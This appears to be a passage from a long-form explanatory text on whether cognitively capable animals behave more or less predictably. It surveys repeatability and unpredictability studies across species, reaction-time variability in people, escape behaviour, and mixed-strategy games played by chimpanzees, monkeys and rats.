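The people and monkeys in the shortcut tests had a reason to change their behavior, but animals also vary when nothing around them seems to have changed. A hermit crab that hides in its shell for ten seconds after one fright may hide for thirty after the next. If variable behavior is a sign of intelligence, we might expect the most capable species to vary most in this way. Biologists have measured this variation in dozens of species, though usually to answer other questions.

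### Repeatability and its limits

To calculate repeatability, researchers test the same individuals several times and split the variance in their behavior (the average squared distance from the mean) into variance between individuals and variance within them, from one occasion to the next. Repeatability is the variance between individuals as a share of the total:

R = V(between) ÷ [V(between) + V(within)].

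Repeatability is a weaker guide to predictability than its name suggests, because two populations can have the same repeatability even when individuals vary more in one than in the other. Suppose the trait is how many hours a day crabs spend feeding. In one population, the variance is 4 between individuals and 6 within them, so repeatability is 4 ÷ (4 + 6), or 0.4. In another, the variances are 1 and 1.5, so repeatability is 1 ÷ (1 + 1.5), which is also 0.4. But someone who predicted a crab's feeding time from its own average would typically be off by about 2.4 hours in the first population (the square root of 6) and 1.2 hours in the second.

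Repeatability can also be low in very rigid animals. If every wasp in a colony performed the same routine in almost the same way, the variance between wasps might be 0.01 and the variance within each wasp 0.09. Repeatability would be only 0.1, although every wasp would be extremely predictable. Repeatability is high only when individuals differ from one another as well as being consistent.

The largest early survey of repeatability, a 2009 meta-analysis, pooled 759 earlier estimates from 98 species, ranging from fruit flies to elephant seals but excluding domesticated and zoo animals. The average repeatability was 0.37, so lasting differences between individuals accounted for a little over a third of the variance in behavior. Aggression and habitat choice were among the most repeatable behaviors, and mate preference was among the least, possibly because a female's preferences change with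 her age, her condition and the males she has already met.

The meta-analysis also found little support for the popular idea that invertebrates are more rigid than vertebrates because their nervous systems are less flexible. If they were more rigid, they should vary less from one occasion to the next, which would tend to raise their repeatability. Across all the estimates, repeatability did not clearly differ between the two groups (p = 0.095). Invertebrates were more repeatable when courtship was excluded (an average effect of 0.45, against 0.33 for vertebrates), but vertebrates were more repeatable when mate preference was excluded (0.43 against 0.39). The result therefore depended on which behaviors researchers had studied in each group.

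Birds and mammals, which generally have larger brains for their size than other vertebrates, had more repeatable behavior than fish, amphibians and reptiles in the laboratory (0.36 against 0.24) but not in the field. The laboratory difference could mean that larger-brained animals are more consistent, but it could equally mean that individual birds and mammals differ more from one another. The overall difference also disappeared when the analysis left out two unusually large studies, so I would give it little weight.

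### Measuring unpredictability

Unpredictability is a better measure for this question because it describes the scatter in one individual's behavior without dividing it by the differences between individuals. To estimate it, researchers record the same animal many times. They then subtract the animal's average, its responses to known conditions, and any steady change over time, such as getting used to the test, which leaves the residual.

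In an ordinary statistical model, the residuals have the same spread for every individual. The newer method, which behavioral ecologists borrowed from other fields, lets the spread differ. It fits two equations at once. The first predicts the behavior of animal *j*:

behavior = average of *j* + response of *j* to conditions + residual.

The second describes how widely that animal's residuals are spread:

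log(σⱼ) = m + dⱼ.

Here σⱼ is the standard deviation of the animal's residuals, m is the typical value for the population on a logarithmic scale, and dⱼ is the amount by which this animal differs from it. An animal with a high dⱼ is unpredictable. Fitting the equations together matters because an error in an animal's estimated average also affects its residuals, and a joint model can allow for this.

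Hertel, Royauté and colleagues (2021), in *Biologging reveals individual variation in behavioural predictability in the wild*, used GPS collars to record the hourly positions of 62 female brown bears in Sweden for 50 days each summer. Within one summer, the standard deviation of each bear's daily travel ranged from 1.1 to 5.5 kilometers. Bears that were unpredictable in one year tended to be unpredictable in others too, so a bear's unpredictability seems to be a lasting trait, like its average daily travel.

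Bears that moved farther and were more active by day were also less predictable. Hertel and colleagues had expected this, because such bears are more likely to run into people, and earlier experiments had found that an encounter can change a bear's activity for up to three days. If that is the explanation, some of these bears were reacting to encounters that their collars didn't record, and someone who knew about those encounters might have found the bears quite predictable.

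This problem affects all estimates of unpredictability. The residual includes measurement error and the animal's reactions to unmeasured conditions inside or outside its body, as well as any real randomness in its behavior. For example, hunger and hormone levels change from day to day, and few studies record them. A large residual means only that the researchers could not predict the animal's behavior from what they had measured.

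### Surveys of many species

Individual animals commonly differ in how unpredictable they are. Mitchell, Beckmann and Biro (2021), in *Understanding the unexplained*, analyzed 39 datasets of repeated measurements of behavior or of physiological traits such as metabolism. The animals ranged from guppies and hermit crabs to baboons and elephants. For each dataset, they divided the standard deviation of individuals' scatter around their own averages by the mean scatter. The overall figure was 0.26 (95% interval 0.21 to 0.31). If a typical hermit crab's hiding time varied by 10 seconds around its average, the variation for other crabs would commonly be two or three seconds higher or lower.

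Estimates ranged across datasets from 0.03, which means almost no difference between individuals, to 0.76. Mitchell and colleagues collected the data through an informal search and caution that the overall figure is only a rough estimate.

They had expected individuals to differ more in the field, where researchers control conditions less, but field studies usually had lower values. This may be because uncontrolled conditions add a similar amount of scatter to every animal's behavior, which makes individual differences small by comparison. Field and laboratory studies also used different tests. Field studies often measured boldness by the distance at which an animal fled from an approaching person, while laboratory studies more often measured how long an animal took to come out of hiding.

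Comparing the species in these data by brain size wouldn't show which are the least predictable, because the figure of 0.26 describes how much individuals differ in unpredictability, not how unpredictable they are. A species would score zero if its members were all equally erratic or all equally steady.

Second, Mitchell and colleagues rescaled each dataset to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This was reasonable, since they had to combine times, distances and hormone levels, but it removes the information needed to rank species. The two imaginary crab populations had variances of 4 and 6 in one case and 1 and 1.5 in the other. After rescaling, both would have variances of 0.4 and 0.6, which would hide the second population's greater predictability.

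A larger survey has the same limits. *Phylogenetic meta-analysis reveals system-specific behavioural type–behavioural predictability correlations* (Horváth, Garamszegi and Herczeg, 2023) combined 93 estimates from 44 species to test whether an individual's average activity or risk-taking is related to its predictability. It found no general relationship (−0.05, interval −0.56 to 0.45, on a scale similar to a correlation).

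The two are often related, but the direction varies. About two-thirds of the separate estimates were statistically significant, some positive and others negative. Hermit crabs that come out of their shells quickly tend to be more predictable than shy ones, while bold Namibian rock agamas, a kind of lizard, are less predictable. Horváth and colleagues suggest that natural selection has favored different combinations in different places.

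This relationship did not differ between vertebrates and invertebrates. The analysis compared correlations, not amounts of scatter, so it does not show that the two groups are equally predictable. Horváth and colleagues also rescaled each dataset, and neither survey included a measure of cognitive capability.

Mitchell and colleagues had 19 estimates of the correlation between an individual's unpredictability in one trait and its unpredictability in another. The average was 0.14, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.29. In the bears, by contrast, females whose daily travel was unpredictable also tended to have unpredictable levels of daytime activity. The overall result is too uncertain to rule out a general tendency to be unpredictable, but it gives little reason to think that one measurement could represent an animal's behavior as a whole, let alone a species'.

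### Individuality with and without much cognition

Even animals with simple nervous systems can show lasting differences between individuals. Horváth and colleagues' data include woodlice, snails and the beadlet sea anemone, which has a nerve net but no brain. Anemones retract their tentacles when disturbed, and individuals can differ in how long they usually take to reopen. Something like a personality is therefore poor evidence that an animal is intelligent.

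Individuals can behave differently even when they have the same genes and nearly the same upbringing. In 2017 David Bierbach, Kate Laskowski and Max Wolf reported an experiment with Amazon mollies, an all-female fish species that produces genetically identical daughters. The researchers separated young fish at birth and raised them in nearly identical conditions, but the fish still developed consistent differences in behavior. Giving other fish more social contact as they grew up did not change how much individuals differed.

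Fruit flies show a similar pattern. In 2015 Sean Buchanan, Jamey Kain and Benjamin de Bivort reported that individual flies tend to favor left or right turns as they walk, even in inbred strains whose members are almost genetically identical. A fly's preference lasts for life, but its offspring don't inherit it. Small accidents of development are a plausible cause, and they can affect simple nervous systems as well as complex ones.

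Great apes differ from one another in more obviously cognitive ways. Bohn, Eckert and colleagues tested 43 captive chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans every two weeks for a year and a half (*Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities*, 2023). In one task, an experimenter shook one of two cups, and the ape had to infer from the sound or silence which cup held food. In others, it had to choose the larger of two amounts, follow a person's gaze, or wait for a bigger reward.

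More than 75% of the *reliable* variance in scores came from stable differences between apes, and less than 25% from factors that changed between sessions, such as attention or motivation. An ape that was good at a task was usually still good at it months later.

These percentages are not comparable with the average repeatability of 0.37, because the researchers first removed measurement error. They estimated reliability, the share of variance in the scores that is not measurement error, at a little over 0.75 for most tasks. If 75% of the reliable variance is stable, stable differences explain at least about 56% of the variance in the scores (0.75 × 0.75). On the task of choosing the larger amount, nearly all the reliable variance was stable, but reliability was only 0.47, so the apes' scores fluctuated a lot even though their underlying ability hardly did.

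Most other animals have less stable test scores. *The repeatability of cognitive performance* (2018), a meta-analysis, reports mean repeatabilities between 0.15 and 0.28. In *A behavioural syndrome, but less evidence for a relationship with cognitive traits*, repeatability ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 for personality traits and from 0.13 to 0.26 for the cognitive traits that were repeatable. Decision accuracy was not repeatable. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* reports that an individual's results often change from one self-control test to the next.

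Apes may seem to have more stable minds than other animals because they were tested more thoroughly. Bohn and colleagues tested the same apes at up to 28 points in time and had enough data to separate ability from measurement error, which most studies of other animals can't do. With only a few trials per animal, luck and learning between tests could both lower repeatability. We can't conclude that apes are more consistent than mice until someone has tested mice as thoroughly.

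### The same task for different species

One way around the differences between studies is to give several species the same task. *Divergent Solutions to Visual Problem Solving across Mammalian Species* (Mustafar, Harvey and colleagues, 2018) tested four rats, six tree shrews, two macaques and five people. (Tree shrews are small mammals, more closely related to primates than rats are.) In each trial, participants saw three lights side by side and had to choose the one that flickered. The animals earned food for correct choices. At first the other two lights were much dimmer, which made the task easier. The researchers then brightened them in stages until only the flicker distinguished the correct light.

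The rats learned more slowly than the monkeys and tree shrews, and did worse as the lights became more alike. In their first sessions at the hardest level, they were right on 29 to 36% of trials, where chance was 33%. The monkeys scored 48 and 59%, and the tree shrews 56 to 72%. Tree shrews have much smaller brains than macaques, so this ranking doesn't simply follow brain size.

The rats' errors followed a pattern. Rats avoid open spaces and stay near walls, and in this test they tended to avoid the middle position. At the easiest level, a reward partly overcame this tendency. After finding food in the middle, rats chose it again on 28% of the next trials, compared with 10% after finding nothing there. At the hardest level, a reward made almost no difference (7% compared with 8%). The rats had largely stopped using the lights and were relying on a preference for the sides.

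The rats' behavior was less closely tied to the task than the monkeys' was, but it was not more random. An observer who knew which light was flickering would have found the rats less predictable, because the flicker no longer explained their choices. But an observer who couldn't see the lights could still have predicted that a rat would probably avoid the middle, and would have had less basis for predicting what a trained monkey would do.

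The researchers tested too few animals to conclude much about the species in general. The rats may also have been at a disadvantage, since they are nocturnal and the apparatus required a position they dislike. Because the researchers kept them only mildly hungry, they may have been content with the food they got by chance.

Variability is hard to compare on any task with right answers, because an accurate animal's results can't vary much. If an animal is right with probability p on every trial, the variance of its results is p × (1 − p). At 70% correct, this is 0.21, and at 95% it is about 0.05. A species that finds a task easy will therefore be more consistent on it, whatever its behavior is like elsewhere. A fairer comparison would adjust the difficulty until both species were about equally accurate.

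Nguyen and Reinagel (2022), in *Different Forms of Variability Could Explain a Difference Between Human and Rat*, used data that allow rats and people to be compared at similar accuracy. Both had watched a display in which some dots moved together and the rest moved at random, and reported which way the dots that moved together were drifting. In one example, a rat was right on 82% of trials when 65% of the dots moved together, and a person was right on 83% when only 10% did. Even then, both species varied from trial to trial in how long they took and whether they were right.

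Rats usually made their mistakes quickly, while people tended to make theirs slowly. To explain this, Nguyen and Reinagel used a standard model in which evidence for each answer builds up, with some noise, until it reaches one of two thresholds. In the simplest version, right and wrong answers take equally long on average. If the starting point varies, it sometimes lies close to the wrong threshold, which produces fast errors like those of the rats. If the rate at which evidence builds up varies, errors are most common when the rate is low, which produces slow errors like those of people.

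Neither kind of variation has to be random. Nguyen and Reinagel simulated an animal with a fixed preference for the right-hand side. Its starting point was closer to the correct answer when the dots moved right and farther away when they moved left. The simulated animal made fast errors, as rats do, even though its starting point didn't vary randomly. They also tested another systematic source of variation, a preference for whichever side had brought the last reward. A species can therefore appear noisier because researchers left a simple habit out of their model. The data don't determine the model's true settings for either species, and the settings that fitted rats and people overlapped a good deal, so the study doesn't show that people are more or less variable than rats overall.

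Closely related species can differ more in how they learn a task than in how they perform once trained. Jaramillo and Zador (2014), in *Mice and rats achieve similar levels of performance*, trained ten mice and ten rats to classify sounds as high or low. The boundary between the two categories then changed every 300 trials. Rats mastered the basic task in an average of 9.8 sessions, with a standard deviation of 0.9, and mice in 18.1 sessions, with a standard deviation of 4.2. Mice therefore varied more from one another, even as a proportion of the average (23% against 9%). After training, however, the two species performed about equally well and adjusted to a new boundary about equally fast.

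This is a difference between individuals in learning time, and it doesn't mean any one mouse was unpredictable. It is also evidence against the idea that the quicker species should be more variable, though two species are far too few to establish a pattern.

### Steadier reactions in people with higher test scores

Researchers have studied the link between capability and unpredictability most thoroughly in people. In *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age*, Der and Deary (2017) tested 2,196 people in the west of Scotland, aged about 30, 50 or 69. In a simple task, participants pressed a button as soon as a zero appeared. In a harder one, they pressed whichever of four buttons matched the digit on the screen. They also took a ten-minute test of verbal and numerical reasoning.

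People with higher reasoning scores had steadier reaction times. The table gives the correlations between reasoning scores and three measures of reaction time. The last column uses only the variation that a person's average speed doesn't predict.

| Task | Age | Average time | Variation between trials | Variation after allowing for average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 30 | −0.27 | −0.21 | −0.06 |
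| Simple | 50 | −0.30 | −0.21 | −0.04 |
| Simple | 69 | −0.32 | −0.24 | −0.05 |
| Four-choice | 30 | −0.44 | −0.34 | −0.12 |
| Four-choice | 50 | −0.47 | −0.31 | −0.07 |
| Four-choice | 69 | −0.53 | −0.26 | 0.00 |

The link with steadiness nearly disappears in the last column. People who react more slowly also tend to have more variable reaction times. In the four-choice task, 30-year-olds averaged 539 milliseconds with a typical spread of 100, and 69-year-olds averaged 729 with a spread of 140. The spread was about 19% of the average in both groups. Most of the extra variation in people with lower scores therefore seems to go with slower reactions.

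The adjusted figures may understate the link. In the simple task, repeated measurements of a person's variation correlated at only 0.20, so the measure was very noisy, and noise weakens correlations. The adjustment could also remove part of a real effect. If a person's attention occasionally lapses, a few very slow responses will raise both the average and the spread, so subtracting the effect of the average will also subtract some of the spread that the lapses caused.

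People's slowest reaction times usually correlate more strongly with intelligence than their fastest ones do, a pattern psychologists call the worst performance rule. Schubert's *A meta-analysis of the worst performance rule* combined 23 datasets with 3,767 participants. The correlation with cognitive ability was −0.18 for the fastest responses, −0.28 for average responses and −0.33 for the slowest. The fastest responses therefore accounted for about 3% of the variance in ability, and the slowest for about 11%.

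*Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* describes one interpretation, in which people with lower scores can sometimes do very well but are more likely to have an extremely bad trial. Lapses of attention could explain this. According to *A Differential–Developmental Model (DDM)*, someone whose attention lapses for longer will have some very slow responses but can still respond fast when the signal happens to appear at the right moment. Such lapses may also help explain why reaction times become steadier during childhood and less steady again in adulthood.

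The slowest responses are only slightly more informative than the average, though. According to *The Worst Performance Rule, or the Not-Best Performance Rule?*, Schubert noted that most of the increase came between the fastest and the average responses, and suggested calling the effect the "not-best performance" rule. The intervals for average and slow responses also overlap considerably (−0.38 to −0.18 and −0.41 to −0.24). *Do Attentional Lapses Account for the Worst Performance Rule?* lists a few studies that didn't find the effect. These findings fit Der and Deary's result that variation adds little once average speed is known.

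The link between variability and ability can also change direction with the task. In *Inferring Cognitive Abilities from Response Times to Web-Administered Survey Items*, people whose response times varied more from question to question had slightly higher ability. Survey questions differ in difficulty, and it is sensible to spend longer on the hard ones. The study's first analysis did not separate such adjustments from plain inconsistency. In a reaction-time test, by contrast, steadiness is a sign of ability because every trial of a given task is much the same and the best strategy is to respond quickly every time.

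These correlations are also about differences between people, so they don't show that humans are steadier than chimpanzees, or chimpanzees steadier than rats. A trait can vary with ability differently within a species than across species. For instance, larger-brained species of bird are more innovative, but this alone doesn't show that the ravens with the largest brains innovate most.

### The missing comparison

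No study has yet measured how unpredictable individuals are in the same behavior across many species and compared the results with a separate measure of each species' cognitive capability, so we do not know whether more capable animals are more predictable, less predictable or neither. Horváth and colleagues describe even the evolutionary study of predictability within species as "still in the pioneering stage".

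Such a study would need many measurements of each animal, across dozens of species. Mitchell and colleagues looked for datasets with at least 20 individuals and five measurements of each, and Horváth and colleagues required at least six. Miller and colleagues' project on fear of novelty recorded the same delay, in seconds, for 136 species of birds, but it was not designed to estimate how much each bird's delay varied, and retesting birds after two weeks gives too few measurements. Audet and colleagues tested 15 species on the same problems, but the birds were learning as they went, so much of the change between trials was improvement.

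Choosing units would also be difficult. A bear that varies by a kilometer a day is not necessarily less predictable than a snail that varies by a meter. Dividing each animal's variation by its average would help, but the reaction-time studies found that this doesn't always remove the effect of the average. Researchers would probably have to choose a behavior that means much the same thing in every species, which is hard to do for animals as different as crabs and apes.

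Even a clear finding that apes are less predictable than fish in the same test would have more than one possible explanation. The apes' behavior might be noisier, or they might be responding to things the researchers had not recorded, such as a quarrel that morning or a memory of the last test. Some animals also benefit from being hard to predict, for example when fleeing a predator, and in such cases randomness would not be a failure of control.

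## Unpredictability that serves a purpose

A predator that can predict which way its prey will run can cut it off, so prey may do better by fleeing unpredictably. In 1970 D. A. Humphries and P. M. Driver called such behavior protean, after Proteus, the Greek sea god who kept changing shape to avoid capture. In 1997 the psychologist Geoffrey Miller extended the idea to primates, arguing that hunting and everyday social competition had favored an ability to act randomly, because rivals also try to predict what an animal will do. If Miller is right, unpredictability could matter most to animals with clever opponents, though some of the best-measured examples come from insects.

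### Escaping from predators

A cockroach turns and runs when it feels a puff of air like the one an approaching predator makes. In *Cockroaches Keep Predators Guessing by Using Preferred Escape Trajectories*, Domenici, Booth and colleagues (2008) startled five cockroaches 75 to 93 times each with puffs from many directions. The cockroaches' escape routes clustered at about 90, 120, 150 and 180 degrees from the source of the puff (180 degrees is directly away from it). Another 86 cockroaches, startled only once each, showed nearly the same clusters.

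The escape directions vary, but within limits that mostly keep the cockroach from running toward the threat. If all four directions were equally likely, a predator that knew them would still guess wrong three times out of four. In practice, some directions are more common than others, and their frequencies depend on where the puff of air comes from. Nobody knows how a cockroach's nervous system picks a direction, but only a few nerve cells carry information about the wind to the centers that control the turn.

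Prey may vary their escape routes for reasons other than confusing predators. *Multiple preferred escape trajectories are explained by a geometric model* offers an explanation based on how the prey turns and where the predator's attack ends. If prey often have more than one good escape route, some of their unpredictability could be a side effect.

How much an animal's path varies is a poor measure of how hard it is to predict. An animal that swings widely from side to side in a regular rhythm varies a lot, but a predator could learn the rhythm. In *Unpredictability of escape trajectory explains predator evasion ability and microhabitat preference* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2017), the researchers therefore used entropy, a measure from information theory:

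H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of each possible next movement. Suppose an animal can go straight, left or right. If it goes straight 90% of the time and turns each way 5% of the time, its entropy is 0.57 bits (using logarithms to base 2). If all three are equally likely, its entropy is 1.58 bits, the most it can be with three options.

Moore and colleagues simulated attacks on wild-caught desert rodents in enclosures in their natural habitat. They compared two species of jerboa, which hop and run on two legs, with jirds, which run on four. One jerboa species was clearly less predictable than the jirds. The other was also less predictable, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Both jerboa species leaped more than the jirds, and the less predictable of the two also turned more, so much of the difference probably comes from having legs suited to jumping.

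Partly because the jerboas also spent more time in the open, the researchers infer that they are better at escaping owls and snakes. But the researchers did not observe real attacks, and it is uncertain how much unpredictability helps. *Behavioral anatomy of a hunt* describes two experiments with people. In one, people found erratic targets on a screen harder to catch. In the other, which used virtual reality, erratic movement made people less accurate only when it was combined with predictable movement.

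In *Responsive robotic prey reveal how predators adapt to predictability in escape tactics* (Szopa-Comley and Ioannou, 2022), blue acara cichlids, a predatory fish, chased artificial prey that a robot moved from below the tank. The prey always fled at the same angle for some fish and at random angles for others. Both groups caught the prey equally quickly. Fish that couldn't anticipate the direction approached at an intermediate speed and accelerated harder when the prey fled at a sharp angle toward them. The prey swam in a straight line once it had set off, and cichlids can correct their course during a chase. A predator that can't adjust its strike might do worse against prey that flees at random angles.

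Escaping unpredictably might also be demanding for the prey. In *Condition dependence of (un)predictability in escape behavior of a grasshopper species*, Winter, Wirsching and Schielzeth (2023) injected 66 steppe grasshoppers with dead bacteria to provoke an immune response and left another 66 untreated. They then chased each grasshopper ten times with a moving device. The injected grasshoppers jumped an average of 51 centimeters, compared with 64 for the others, and their distances varied less from jump to jump. The treatment did not affect how much they varied the angle of the jump or how close they let the device come.

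Winter and colleagues suspect that varying jump distance requires efficient cognition, which a sick grasshopper can't maintain. A simpler explanation is that weakened grasshoppers couldn't make their longest jumps, which would reduce both the average distance and the variation. Variation as a proportion of each animal's average hardly changed, which fits this explanation, though the researchers doubt that shorter jumps explain everything. Even if varying the distance does require cognition, a healthy grasshopper has enough for it.

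### Spontaneous turns in fruit flies

An escaping animal is responding to a threat, but animals can also vary their behavior when nothing around them changes. Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007), in *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, studied this in fruit flies. They glued each fly to a small hook inside an evenly lit white drum, where it could beat its wings but not leave its place, and measured for 30 minutes how strongly it tried to turn. The flies kept suddenly trying to turn left or right, at irregular intervals.

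The flies had more long gaps between turns than they would have had if they turned at random at a constant rate. With an average of one turn per second, for example, that kind of randomness would make fewer than 1% of gaps last more than five seconds. The simplest explanation for the turns, random noise in the fly's nervous system that triggers them at a constant rate, therefore doesn't fit the data.

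Maye and colleagues tested whether the rate itself drifted at random by shuffling the order of each fly's gaps. Shuffling should make little difference if each gap is independent of earlier ones, but it destroyed some of the structure in the flies' sequences. More complicated random models matched the data better, but not fully. The researchers could also forecast a fly's turning force better with nonlinear models, in which a small change in conditions can have a disproportionate effect.

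They concluded that an unstable process in the fly's brain helps to generate the turns. Such a process can be very hard to predict even if it follows a fixed rule. Take the rule

x(new) = 4x(1 − x).

Starting from 0.300 and applying it ten times gives about 0.04. Starting from 0.301 gives about 0.62. An observer who measured the starting point slightly wrong would soon be unable to predict the result, although nothing in the rule is random. (This rule is only an illustration. Maye and colleagues think the flies' behavior combines unstable processes with some noise.)

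A later reanalysis, *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results*, also found little randomness in the flies' turns. The unexplained variation in an animal's behavior may therefore have structure even when the data include every outside cause. Maye and colleagues suggest that the pattern of long and short gaps between turns helps flies search for scarce food. This is plausible because similar patterns are efficient in mathematical models of searching, but the experiment did not test whether these flies would find more food than flies that turned at random.

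### A game in which any fixed choice loses

Game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each player's best choice depends on what others do, shows when unpredictability is an advantage. Suppose two players each choose left or right at the same moment. One player, the matcher, earns 3 if both choose left and 1 if both choose right. The other, the mismatcher, earns 1 if the choices differ. In each cell of the table, the matcher's payoff comes first.

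| | Mismatcher plays left | Mismatcher plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Matcher plays left | 3, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Matcher plays right | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If both players choose left, the mismatcher should switch to right. The matcher should then follow, the mismatcher should go back to left, and so on. The players can settle only on mixed strategies, in which each chooses at random with specific probabilities.

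Let q be the probability that the mismatcher plays left. The matcher then earns an average of 3q by playing left and 1 − q by playing right. If one of these were larger, the matcher would always make that choice, and the mismatcher could take advantage of it. The two must therefore be equal:

3q = 1 − q, so q = 1/4.

Now let p be the probability that the matcher plays left. The mismatcher earns 1 − p by playing left and p by playing right, and these are equal when p is 1/2. At this point, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The matcher earns an average of 0.75 per round and the mismatcher 0.5.

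The result is surprising because the matcher gets the extra reward for matching on the left, yet the mismatcher has to favor one side. If the mismatcher played each side half the time, the matcher could always play left and earn 1.5 per round, twice as much as at equilibrium.

The mismatcher's best strategy is also less random than an even split, since it plays right three times out of four. The matcher can't exploit this, because matching on the right earns so little. But the order of the choices must still be unpredictable. If the mismatcher played left on exactly every fourth round, the proportions would be correct, but a matcher who noticed the pattern would win every time.

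### Chimpanzees, monkeys and rats against opponents

Chimpanzees come close to these proportions. Martin, Bhui and colleagues (2014), in *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions*, had three chimpanzee mothers each play against their own offspring on touchscreens for cubes of apple. In three games with different payoffs, game theory predicted that the mismatchers would play right 50%, 75% and 80% of the time, and they did so 50%, 73% and 79% of the time. The second game has the same equilibrium as the example above.

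The researchers also had 16 Japanese students and 12 men from a village in Guinea play the third game. People's choices differed from the equilibrium by an average of 13.5 percentage points, compared with 2 for the chimpanzees. The chimpanzees played many more rounds, but they were still closer to the equilibrium when the researchers compared only the first 400. A lack of motivation probably doesn't explain the gap, because the students played for tiny sums and the villagers for large ones, yet the two groups played similarly.

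Martin and colleagues suggest that chimpanzees may be especially good at competitive games because they compete so much in daily life, but six experienced animals from one laboratory are a small sample for a claim about the species. A learning model that used an opponent's past choices and each player's preference for one side also predicted the chimpanzees' choices better than people's. This comparison left out a quarter of the chimpanzees' sessions, in which they hardly ever changed sides. Some of that predictability follows from the equilibrium, since a player who chooses the right-hand side 80% of the time is easy to predict. But the chimpanzees also adjusted more strongly than people did to what their opponents had recently done. They seem to have found the right proportions by learning quickly from experience, which is different from choosing at random.

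Monkeys also become less predictable when this earns them more rewards. *Mechanisms for Stochastic Decision Making in the Primate Frontal Cortex* (Lee and Wang, 2009) describes experiments that Lee, Dominic Barraclough and their colleagues began publishing in 2004. Three monkeys looked at one of two targets and got a reward if a computer had chosen the same one. At first the computer chose at random, so a monkey would be rewarded half the time whatever it did. The monkeys settled into strong habits, with one choosing the right-hand target in 70% of trials, another in 90% and the third in 33%.

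The computer then began to look for patterns in each monkey's choices and use them against it. The monkeys' rates of choosing the right-hand target moved to 49%, 51% and 49%. They still tended to follow the win-stay, lose-shift rule, because the computer ignored past rewards. When the researchers made the computer use past rewards as well, the monkeys followed the rule much less.

A monkey can choose unpredictably without understanding randomness. If it learns to favor the left, the computer stops matching it there. The left then brings fewer rewards, so ordinary learning from reward pushes the monkey back toward the right. Lee and Wang found that a simple learning model, similar to the one for the grackles, described the monkeys' choices reasonably well. Against the most demanding version of the computer, the model fit better than a plain win-stay, lose-shift rule in 62 of 97 sessions.

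Rats can apparently even stop using past rewards to guide their choices. In *Behavioral Variability through Stochastic Choice and Its Gating by Anterior Cingulate Cortex* (Tervo, Proskurin and colleagues, 2014), rats chose between two ports and could get a reward only if a computer had failed to predict their choice. A rat choosing at random would win half the time. Against the weakest of three prediction programs, some rats eventually won up to 60% of the time, so they must have learned and exploited something about how the program worked.

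This did not work against the strongest program, and the rats' choices became much closer to random. To test whether these rats were still paying attention to rewards, the researchers secretly changed the task so that one pattern, such as left-left-right, always earned a reward. Repeating the pattern would earn a reward on 33% of trials, and choosing at random would earn one on about 16%. Eight rats that had faced the middle program reached about 24% by the third session, but sixteen that had faced the strongest program reached only 14.5%, no better than chance.

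Simulations by Tervo and colleagues suggest that the rats didn't miss the simple pattern just because they were testing too many complicated ones. Learners in the simulations that tracked up to six previous choices could still find it. None of these learners matched the rats both in doing well against the strongest program and in doing badly afterward, unless the researchers cut off the learners' information about rewards. The researchers also traced the change to the anterior cingulate cortex, a brain region that helps animals use what they have learned about a task. Signals from another region, the locus coeruleus, seem to reduce the cortex's influence when the animal's expectations keep failing.

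Rats, then, had to learn more to outwit a weak opponent than to be unpredictable to a strong one. Random choice was a sensible fallback, but it put them at a disadvantage once the opponent was gone. People have a similar tendency. *Balancing model-based and memory-free action selection under competitive pressure* reports that players in a competitive game chose more randomly after losses, and that those who did so most were less successful against both simulated and real opponents. It notes that this could still be a safe default against an opponent who is good at predicting.

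### Rewarding animals for variety

Animals can also become more variable without an opponent if they are rewarded for variety. In 1985 Suzanne Page and Allen Neuringer trained pigeons to make eight pecks across two keys in any order, which allows 2⁸, or 256, sequences. In the strictest version, a pigeon got food only if its sequence differed from each of its last 50. A bird that pecked at random would succeed about 82% of the time, since the chance of avoiding 50 earlier random sequences is (255/256)⁵⁰.

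The pigeons learned to produce highly varied sequences. When food came just as often but no longer depended on what they pecked, their sequences became much more repetitive, so the variety was not simply a reaction to missing some rewards. Page and Neuringer also trained pigeons to vary their pecks when the keys were one color and to repeat a particular sequence when they were another. They concluded that variability is an operant, a feature of behavior that rewards can strengthen directly, like the force or speed of a peck.

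Karen Pryor and her colleagues reported a more striking example in 1969. They trained two rough-toothed dolphins by rewarding a different action in each of several sessions. The dolphins eventually performed actions the trainers had not taught them, including some that nobody had seen in the species before. These would count as innovations, at least for the individual, although the trainers had created unusually strong incentives to innovate.

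Some researchers doubt that such animals learn variability itself. Armando Machado showed in the 1990s that pigeons could produce varied sequences when the reward depended on how often they switched between keys, so variety may be a by-product of learning to switch. In 2020 Siv Nergaard and Per Holth argued more generally that ordinary learning about individual actions is enough to explain the variety. Under Page and Neuringer's rule, sequences that a pigeon uses often usually go unrewarded and become less common, while rare ones usually earn food and become more common. The pigeon then keeps changing its behavior without having learned a general rule like "do something different."

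This explanation fits the pigeons well and resembles what happened to the monkeys. It can also account for the two colors, because a pigeon could learn about each sequence separately under each color. The dolphins are harder to explain this way, because reward can't have made an action more common before the animal first performed it. However, animals often try new things when a familiar action stops earning a reward, and the trainers could then reward whatever appeared. Two dolphins are too few to settle whether they learned a general rule. On either view, rewards can make a pigeon very unpredictable without making it any better at solving problems.

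### Unpredictable players with fixed goals

A simple computer program could play the mismatcher's part perfectly in the game above. It would draw a random number between 0 and 1 and play left if the number was below 0.25. Its past choices would not help anyone predict the next one, but it would have no intelligence and wouldn't need to register whether it had won. An intelligent player who cared only about maximizing earnings might choose the same way, because any detectable pattern would cost it money. An observer who saw only their choices could not tell the two apart.

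Changing the payoffs would help distinguish a mismatcher who is trying to win from the simple program. If the matcher's reward for matching on the left rises from 3 to 4, the equation becomes 4q = 1 − q, and the mismatcher should now play left a fifth of the time. Against an opponent who adapts to the new payoffs, a mismatcher who is trying to win should move toward a fifth, while the simple program will stay at a quarter. The chimpanzees did change their proportions from game to game, which is evidence that they were pursuing the apple even though their individual choices varied.

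A player that fails to adjust may still have had a goal. Tervo and colleagues' rats became unpredictable while trying to get rewards, then missed an easy way to get more.

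## Fixed goals pursued by varied means

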